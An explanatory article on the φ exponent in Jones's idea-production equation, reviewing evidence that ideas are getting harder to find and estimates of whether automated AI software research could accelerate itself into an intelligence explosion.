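# The φ parameter in growth models and its role in forecasts of AI takeoff

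## What φ measures, and when AI research would speed itself up

In growth economics, φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how the stock of existing ideas affects the discovery of new ones. Past ideas can make discovery easier, as computers now do in nearly every kind of research. They can also make it harder, because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. The value of φ reflects the net effect.

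Economists have used φ since the 1990s to study why living standards rise and whether they can keep rising. More recently, AI forecasters have used the equation containing φ to study AI takeoff, a possible period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes much faster. This process could feed on itself, but it fades if the difficulty of improving AI rises faster than a threshold rate, which the equation defines precisely.

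### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put the equation forward in a 1995 paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, which means productivity when the model describes a whole economy and software efficiency when it describes AI. Software efficiency is how little computing power a system needs to reach a given performance. The left side, dA/dt, is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. L is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

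A matters so much because any number of people can use an idea at once. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) gives the example of a computer chip. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same chip design. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, A, and its long-run growth comes from growth in A.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the output of new ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas in a year. Jones suspects the value is lower, since people who work on the same problems partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 74 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also allow for λ above 1, in case researchers make each other more productive.

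φ is the exponent on A, the stock of ideas. When φ is above zero, a larger stock makes each researcher more productive, which Jones calls the standing on shoulders effect. When φ is below zero, each researcher finds less as the stock grows. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond of 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel, and a researcher adds the same amount to A each year no matter how much others have found.

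With the number of researchers fixed, five values of φ give the following:

| φ | Yearly addition to A, each time A doubles | Growth rate of A, each time A doubles | Path of A over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | halves | falls to a quarter | square root of time |
| 0 | stays the same | halves | straight line |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls to 71% | quadratic |
| 1 | doubles | stays the same | exponential |
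| 2 | quadruples | doubles | infinite in finite time |

The modern theory started with φ = 1. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) let the output of new designs rise in proportion to the stock of old ones. He argued that an engineer of his day got more done than an equally educated engineer a century earlier because she could draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems. At φ = 1, that advantage is just large enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth forever. Romer acknowledged how much depended on this choice, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

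If φ is 1, the growth rate of A is δL^λ, so more researchers should mean permanently faster growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that under steady population growth the growth rate of income would itself rise exponentially. This did not happen in the twentieth century. According to Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, the share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, but growth did not rise. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that American income per person has grown at a fairly stable 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Jones's 1995 paper modified Romer's model by letting φ fall below one. According to its abstract in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, his annotated publication list, the modified model fits the time series of industrialised economies.

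In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others proposed another way to reconcile φ = 1 with the facts. In their models, a larger population brings more kinds of product, and growth depends on the research effort behind each product, so adding people doesn't change the growth rate. Jones objected that this works only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, each product line gains researchers and growth speeds up again. If it grows faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth depends on population growth after all. This objection makes the alternative look fragile but doesn't refute it, and Jones conceded that only estimates of the parameters could settle which kind of model fits best.

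### Steady growth when φ is below one

Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below one, the exponent 1 − φ is positive, so a rising A lowers the growth rate. Economists often write 1 − φ as β (beta), which measures how fast proportional improvements get harder as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. The rate holds steady only if researchers keep being added, so that the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom.

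Suppose research effort grows at a rate n. Then L^λ grows at λn. If A grows at a rate g, then A^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/(1 − φ)

Economists call this state, in which A and research effort each grow at a constant rate, a balanced growth path. The economy tends to return to this path because, as Trammell and Korinek note, growth slows when A is above it and speeds up when A is below it. For example, if λ is 1 and research effort grows by 2 percent a year, long-run growth in A is 4 percent a year when φ is 0.5, 2 percent when φ is 0, and about 0.7 percent when φ is −2.

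The formula implies that only continued growth in research effort can sustain growth in A, and as long as humans do the research, that ultimately means population growth. A country that doubles the share of its people in research grows faster for a while and ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had, but its long-run growth rate goes back to where it was. A number of growth theorists disliked this implication enough to look for alternatives.

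Economists who say that "ideas are getting harder to find" mean that φ is below one, not necessarily that it is below zero. Suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and the research staff is fixed. By the time A has quadrupled, each researcher adds twice as much to A every year as before, because past ideas have made research more productive. But A's growth rate has halved, because the yearly addition has only doubled while A has quadrupled. To keep A growing at its original rate, the staff would have to double every time A quadruples.

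Jones distinguishes the two claims in his 2022 review. Proportional improvements get harder whenever β is above zero, but improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder only if φ is below zero, which is a much stronger claim. He says the evidence that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 supports the weaker claim in nearly every case they studied, but the stronger one only in some. Which of the two holds can matter a great deal for AI, but it may not matter much for the economy as a whole, where growth needs ever more researchers either way.

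One more quantity is useful before turning to AI. Along a balanced growth path, A is proportional to L^(λ/β). Doubling research effort therefore leads, eventually, to λ/β doublings of A, relative to where A would have been. This ratio is the returns to research, r:

r = λ/β = λ/(1 − φ)

Doubling the staff produces the r doublings gradually. Growth jumps at first, then falls back as the higher A makes further proportional gains harder.

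### When AI does the research

In everything so far, somebody has to supply the extra researchers from outside the equation. Now suppose AI systems do all of the research on AI software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard way to model this, which he traces back to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec. Let C be the amount of computing power, or compute, that runs the AI researchers. Then the research workforce is

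L = C·A

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* contained no such loop, because better technology does not by itself produce more human scientists.

This step makes some strong assumptions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the workforce grows in proportion to A only if A measures efficiency in running AI systems. More efficient training yields more capable systems rather than more of them. Ord similarly says the model describes a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But the model could overstate the speedup in another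 way, because it uses compute only to run researchers, who also need it to test their ideas.

Now hold C fixed, so that any acceleration has to come from software alone. Substituting C·A for L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

Everything on the right-hand side except A is constant, so how the growth rate changes depends on the exponent λ + φ − 1. If λ + φ is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises. If it equals one, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If it is below one, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

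The condition λ + φ > 1 is equivalent to λ > 1 − φ, to λ > β, and to r > 1. The version with r is probably the easiest to remember. Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which eventually yields r further doublings of efficiency. When r is above one, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than one further doubling.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without more compute. The growth rate must keep rising at a sustained proportional rate, so a temporary burst does not count. In the simple model above, λ + φ > 1 is enough to meet this requirement. The paper's own model adds a condition on capability, meaning the ability of new systems to do things that earlier ones could not do at all.

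AI research can speed itself up even if φ is below one. A fixed research staff couldn't sustain exponential growth in that case, but in AI research the staff grows with A, which adds λ to the exponent. Growth therefore accelerates as long as φ exceeds 1 − λ.

But 1 − λ may not be far below one. If λ is at most one, as Ord and most people who worry about duplicated work assume, then 1 − λ is at least zero, and φ has to be above zero for software progress to accelerate on its own. At λ = 0.8 it has to be above 0.2, and at λ = 0.4 above 0.6. So the sign of φ, which made little difference to the argument about human researchers, can determine whether AI software progress accelerates. If fishing out outweighs standing on shoulders in AI software, φ is negative and progress won't accelerate without more compute, however large the AI workforce is at the start.

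Authors in this literature use the same letters for different quantities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses r for λ/β, as above. Ord uses r for the whole exponent λ + φ, which he writes as 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, his r is 1.3, while λ/β is 1.6. Both versions have their threshold at one, so the mismatch is easy to miss. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses φ for what Jones calls β. Its default value of 0.32 for software corresponds to φ = 0.68 in Jones's equation, so a reader who missed the difference in notation would badly underestimate how much past ideas help in that model.

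### Two invented cases

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that the first doubling of software efficiency under full automation takes a year. These numbers are made up to illustrate how much depends on φ.

If φ is 0.5, then λ + φ is 1.3 and r is 1.6. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.3, so each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.3), or about 81 percent, as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 9.7 months, the third 7.9 and the fourth 6.4. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 56 months in all.

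If φ is −0.2, then λ + φ is 0.6 and r is about 0.67. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(−0.4), and each doubling takes 2^0.4, or about 1.32 times, as long as the last. The second takes 15.8 months, the third 20.9 and the fourth 27.6. Ten doublings take 47 years. The feedback loop is too weak to make up for the growing difficulty, so progress slows but never stops. The slowdown might not be obvious in the first few years.

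Changing the length of the first doubling lengthens or shortens both paths by the same proportion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* bases its first doubling on recent estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With a first doubling of that length, the same ten doublings would take 21 months with φ at 0.5 and more than 17 years with φ at −0.2.

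Taken literally, the accelerating case implies that software efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date, which is absurd. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 81 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes efficiency would actually become infinite. Exponential growth is often a good description of the start of a process that later levels off, and he thinks faster-than-exponential growth could similarly describe a stretch of AI progress until some limit takes over. That limit could still be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. An r above one implies that progress speeds up for as long as the equation holds, but r can't be used to predict how many doublings will happen before it stops holding.

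## The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

If φ equals one, as Romer assumed, a fixed number of researchers should keep A growing at a steady rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* on the American economy as a whole and on computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. For each case they calculated research productivity, the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, research productivity in Jones's equation equals δ/A^β, which is constant only when φ is 1.

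Bloom, Jones and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises A by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas means exponential growth. They did not try to count individual ideas. In the working-paper version (2017), they acknowledge that this is a convenient definition and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a laboratory that always employs 100 people spends more every year without doing more research. Growth per dollar would therefore fall even in Romer's model. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who presumably earn less.

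### Falling research productivity in nearly every case

For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort grew 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

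Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that the same doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Counting different parts of the industry's spending gives factors between 8 and 26.

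The yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds grew about 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. The one exception to falling research productivity is cotton, where productivity rose slightly if research on pesticides and other crop protection is also counted. Yields are an imperfect measure of technology, since they also depend on weather and farming practices. But an essay in an OECD volume reports that broader measures of American agricultural technology also show a slowdown, and that climate and pests do not easily explain it.

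In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in absolute amounts, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. The number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell by a factor of five between 1970 and 2014. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. This figure had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so research productivity in a field can apparently increase before it declines.

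The firm data are the most representative but probably the least precise. For publicly traded companies, Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of new ideas, though all of these can change for other reasons. Research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average. It rose in only 12 percent of the 469 firms whose sales they could follow over three decades. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) found declines in Chinese and German firms as well. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives an average firm-level decline of 5.2 percent a year and a steeper one in China.

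### From research productivity to φ

To get β, Bloom and colleagues divided the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which A grew. For chips, that is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. The working paper's β for the whole economy was 3.4, but the published value is 3.1, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*. The other values of β in the table come from the working paper. The conversions use Bloom and colleagues' assumption that λ = 1, so φ = 1 − β and r = 1/β.

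| Measure of A | β | φ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Corn yield | 7.2 | −6.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yield | 6.8 | −5.8 | 0.15 |
| Soybean yield | 6.3 | −5.3 | 0.16 |
| Cotton yield | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| Firms' employment | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.56 |
| Firms' sales | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms' market value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

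The crop rows cover only seed research. Including crop protection research lowers β to around 4 for corn, soybeans and wheat and makes it negative for cotton.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β because the number of transistors grew more than 20 times as fast as the economy's productivity. Doubling research effort eventually doubles the transistor count about five times, a 32-fold increase, but raises productivity in the whole economy by only about 25 percent. Chip research productivity fell quickly because the industry kept adding researchers, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make this worthwhile.

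Using two other wage series, *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports a β of about 2.5 for the economy and still 0.2 for chips. The estimate for agriculture is less stable. β for the sector as a whole is about 1.5 based on American research spending and about 2.7 based on global spending over a slightly different period. The gap between chips and everything else looks robust to measurement choices of this size, but the second digit of any β in the table does not.

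### Objections to the decline and its explanation

The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. It suits a test of Romer's model because the model predicts exponential growth. But the choice of benchmark can greatly change how much harder research appears to have become. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so even though the percentage gain per researcher had fallen 18-fold, each researcher was adding more than a hundred thousand times as many transistors a year. In the economy as a whole, productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while the percentage gain per researcher fell 41-fold, so each researcher was adding less than a tenth as much even in absolute terms.

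The estimates of β assume that δ is constant and attribute the whole decline to a rising A, but δ may have fallen. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and changes in culture made researchers less productive. If either contributed to the decline, β is lower than the table implies and φ is higher. Better institutions could then reverse some of the decline, which they couldn't do if the only cause were that the easy ideas had already been found.

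Second-wave endogenous growth models, developed by Young, Peretto and others, offer a third explanation, in which a growing population spreads its research over more products. Bloom and colleagues studied single crops and chips largely to test this idea. If growth depends on research per product, research productivity should hold steady within each product, but they found that it fell. Philippe Aghion and colleagues replied in 2025 that when a product becomes hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell describes this reply and accepts that the case studies do not settle the matter.

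Trammell found a different problem with these models. They assume that a fixed number of researchers per product gives exponential growth, and that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Concentrating the same researchers on ever fewer products would then keep accelerating growth, and the gains would outweigh the lost variety. Taken literally, almost all the models imply that an economy could reach infinite output in arbitrarily little time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. Trammell finds it hard to believe that every country and firm has overlooked such an opportunity. Tom Davidson had already noticed in 2021 that one of Peretto's models gives faster-than-exponential growth under most parameter values even if the range of products stays fixed.

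Young's 1998 model avoids this result because extra researchers on any one product soon add very little. With AI researchers, growth in such a model could still accelerate, but perhaps slowly. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It links patents to the records of nearly all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. This separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined, turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. Neither step seems to have weakened. Patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm spent 10 percent more on research, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent in the 2010s.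 The association between a firm's patent growth and its growth in sales per worker also became stronger. But the growth that firms had in common, after controlling for their patents, fell after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily from one firm to another.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy's r of 0.32 is too low as a measure of research itself, because it also reflects whatever else slowed growth. But their evidence does not show that φ = 1. More patents per dollar means that each unit of research adds more to the stock of patents. If patents measure A, that only requires φ to be above zero. They also report that the total patent stock has grown at an increasing rate, but research spending roughly tripled over the period, so the stock's growth rate would have had to triple too for research productivity in Bloom's sense to stay constant.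 Patents also miss ideas that firms keep secret, and the link between spending and patents within a firm may not be causal.

All of these estimates also depend on whose research is counted. Advances in materials science can improve chips without appearing in any chip maker's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that help from other fields would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain a fall unless the help was greater in the early years. They left out the falling price of light because they could not add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The estimate of r depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research they counted. Counting only Intel, for instance, makes measured chip research productivity fall by 13.6 percent a year, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. That lowers r from 5 to about 2.6.

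### Growth data give r but not φ

Even if the measurements are right, they are consistent with severe fishing out or with none on balance. On a balanced growth path, dividing the growth rate of A by that of research effort gives r, the ratio of λ to β, but not λ or β separately. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so r is about 0.27. If λ is 1, β is 3.7 and φ is −2.7. If λ is 0.5, φ is −0.8, and if λ is 0.25, φ is slightly above zero.

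Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because dividing research spending by wages already adjusts for less talented recruits, and partly because economists do not agree on another value. They also argue that people duplicate each other's work less when a field expands gradually. The choice has little effect on their finding that research productivity fell, but a large effect on the estimate of φ.

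The value of r is enough to determine whether growth accelerates, but the pace of any acceleration also depends on λ. In the simple model of AI research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β, which equals λ(1 − 1/r). At r = 2, the exponent is 0.5 if λ is 1 but 0.1 if λ is 0.2.

Periods when research effort and productivity moved differently could separate λ from β, but there have been too few of them. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the American series for effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. Their best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The estimate of r is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, as long as λ is positive.

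Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.13, and 6 of 100 fits to resampled data had a negative λ. This isn't a good reason to think research is useless, because two series that both rise smoothly can be causally linked or unrelated. They conclude that the evidence for a link has to come from elsewhere. The firm-level link between spending and patents is one source, but it doesn't give a value of λ for the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other cases that Bloom and colleagues studied.

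Meta-analyses point to a higher φ. According to Erdil and colleagues, one by Neves and Sequeira in 2018 found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and another by the same pair in 2020 found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. φ may therefore be not far below one, and λ well below one. A lower λ implies a higher φ for any given r, which reduces the conflict with Bloom and colleagues' results. But many of the pooled studies measure output by patents and others by productivity, so their exponents do not all describe the same A.

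### Why r = 1 depends on the units

The choice of A affects the estimates even when the data are perfect. Suppose one economist measures technology as A and another as B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. B grows k times as fast as A, so

(dB/dt)/B = kδ L^λ / A^β = kδ L^λ / B^(β/k)

In the new units β becomes β/k and r becomes kr, while λ stays the same. For example, the number of transistors along one edge of a chip of fixed size is the square root of the total, so k is 0.5. Counting transistors along the edge instead of in total changes the r of chip research from 5 to 2.5 and φ from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the chips and the researchers are the same.

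The threshold for acceleration is r = 1 only because the model of AI research sets the workforce equal to C·A. If efficiency is instead measured as B = A^k, the workforce is C·B^(1/k) and the threshold becomes r = k. The r of 5 for transistors therefore can't show that chip progress would have sustained itself, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of chip researchers. To compare r with 1 for AI, researchers need to measure software efficiency by how much research labour a fixed amount of compute can supply.

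## The case that AI software research yields enough to accelerate

People who expect AI software progress to speed itself up generally agree that ideas get harder to find, but they think the AI workforce would grow faster than the difficulty does. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the standard version of this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

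In one thought experiment, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is shorter still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in the first because the number of papers needed rises by half with each doubling of efficiency, while the number of researchers doubles. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, φ is about 0.4 in the first case and about −0.6 in the second.

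The value of r determines which case is closer to real AI research. Evidence on r for software is limited, and most of it comes from one research institute, Epoch AI.

### From the whole economy to software alone

Davidson first made a similar argument about the economy as a whole in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), where he asked whether world output could be growing by more than 30 percent a year by 2100. For most of the last 10,000 years, he argues, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output into more AI systems. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

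If machines can do every job, growth can accelerate even with a low r, such as the 0.3 or so that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the United States. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, and any improvement in technology lets the economy build more machines faster.

In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff that covers spending on compute, hardware research and software research, and in which AI gradually takes over research tasks. Eth and Davidson cite his earlier estimates that r is about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they warn that both may be somewhat too high. Hardware research therefore seems to be well above the threshold of one, but new chips take years to design and manufacture. Developers can use better software almost immediately, so a loop that runs on software alone could be much faster. To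 accelerate, that loop needs an r above one in software research itself.

### The first estimates for software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents the software results from the 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much playing strength each one adds. Epoch AI converted the gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just over one standard error below the threshold.

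For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only the average rate of improvement over several years and the number of authors publishing in the field. The median r was 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Each estimate rests on effectively one data point, and none is significantly different from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess than to these four and did not regard the results as strong evidence that software progress could accelerate on its own.

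The GATE model uses an r of 1.25 for software, based on these estimates. Together with its β of 0.32, this implies a λ of 0.4. Researchers in GATE duplicate much of each other's work, but past ideas help enough to make up for it. If AI did all the research on a fixed amount of compute, progress would accelerate mildly, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 95 percent as long as the one before.

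### How Davidson gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson think Epoch AI's figures leave out important kinds of progress. Their own best guess for r is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Davidson published a more explicit calculation with Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts from the estimate for computer vision and makes five adjustments:

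| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new ideas for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

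The factor of 2 is the number of times the number of AI researchers would have to double to be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Estimates are about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency took to double in image recognition. Epoch AI found 9 months, but OpenAI found 16 months when it held the level of performance fixed, which excludes gains that only appear at larger scales. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software improves tenfold ten more times, and that three of these tenfold improvements will have happened by 2030.

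Their r describes what happens when research labour doubles but the compute for experiments doesn't. They give labour and compute equal weight, so doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 41 percent, and r is half of λ/β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give a φ of 0.75, a λ/β of 2.4 and an r of 1.2.

The final r is sensitive to the choice of 2 for capability. The evidence that Davidson and Houlden trust more gives 1.7, which would lower r to about 1.0, while a value of 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5. With no adjustment for capability, r would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency gains alone, at 1 to 2, and consider it fairly likely that this version exceeds one too. But they don't apply the last three adjustments in the table to that estimate. Doing so would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore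 depends heavily on how much more research a more capable AI can do than a larger number of the old ones, and the evidence on that is poor.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden treat 1.2 as the middle of a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6 (a factor of three either side). They conclude that there is about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate at first. This percentage follows directly from the range they chose and from their giving equal weight to equal proportional changes within it.

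Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at an AI company, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. An earlier survey asked five AI researchers about this case, and they expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, and they admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

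In the simulations, there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten do. A year of progress here means the combined progress from software and compute in a year at recent rates. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements.

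The value of r has little effect on these two results. If r were exactly one and the limits did not apply, software progress would stay at the pace set by the initial speedup. Making three years of progress in one year would then require an initial speedup of 6, and making ten years of progress would require a speedup of 20. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for the speedup, the chances of these are 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as the full model's 57 and 18 percent. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The full model gives a 41 percent chance of three years of progress within four months, compared with 21 percent at a constant pace.

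At the median values, software progress barely accelerates. At first, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the one before, and r drops below one after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. Progress can be fast even when r is below one. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within the first year.

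### Estimates from publication counts

Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended Epoch AI's method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Language models are a more relevant case than chess engines or image classifiers because they are more likely to be used as automated AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by publications and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models.

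The uncertainty is large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the three 90 percent intervals for r without saying which field each belongs to. The one from 1.07 to 3.21 must be for language models, since Ho and Whitfill say the language-model interval lies above one. If the other two follow the order in which Ho and Whitfill discuss the fields, the interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

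Ho and Whitfill write that they measured research effort by the number of papers, which gives more weight to productive researchers, but Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates did use authors. If each author has been publishing more papers over time, counting papers makes research effort appear to grow faster and r appear lower.

A bigger problem is that ideas spread between fields. For example, residual connections are standard in language models but owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, while counting every vision paper would include much that is irrelevant to language models. As with computer chips, the estimate of r is too low if the missing research grew more slowly than the research Ho and Whitfill counted, and too high if it grew faster.

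Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by about 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, so r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so Ho and Whitfill suspect the true value of r is higher. If effort including academia had grown by 0.8 a year, for instance, r would be about 1.4.

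The measures of progress are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field rather than a yearly series, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They think the evidence for this assumption is weak, since the arrival of reasoning models may have sped up progress.

### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Their paper is a prominent statement of the case, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the paper isn't independent evidence on r, because its numbers come from Ho and Whitfill. Eth and Davidson are also among its authors.

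Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and set the length of the first at 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress. The total is

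4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

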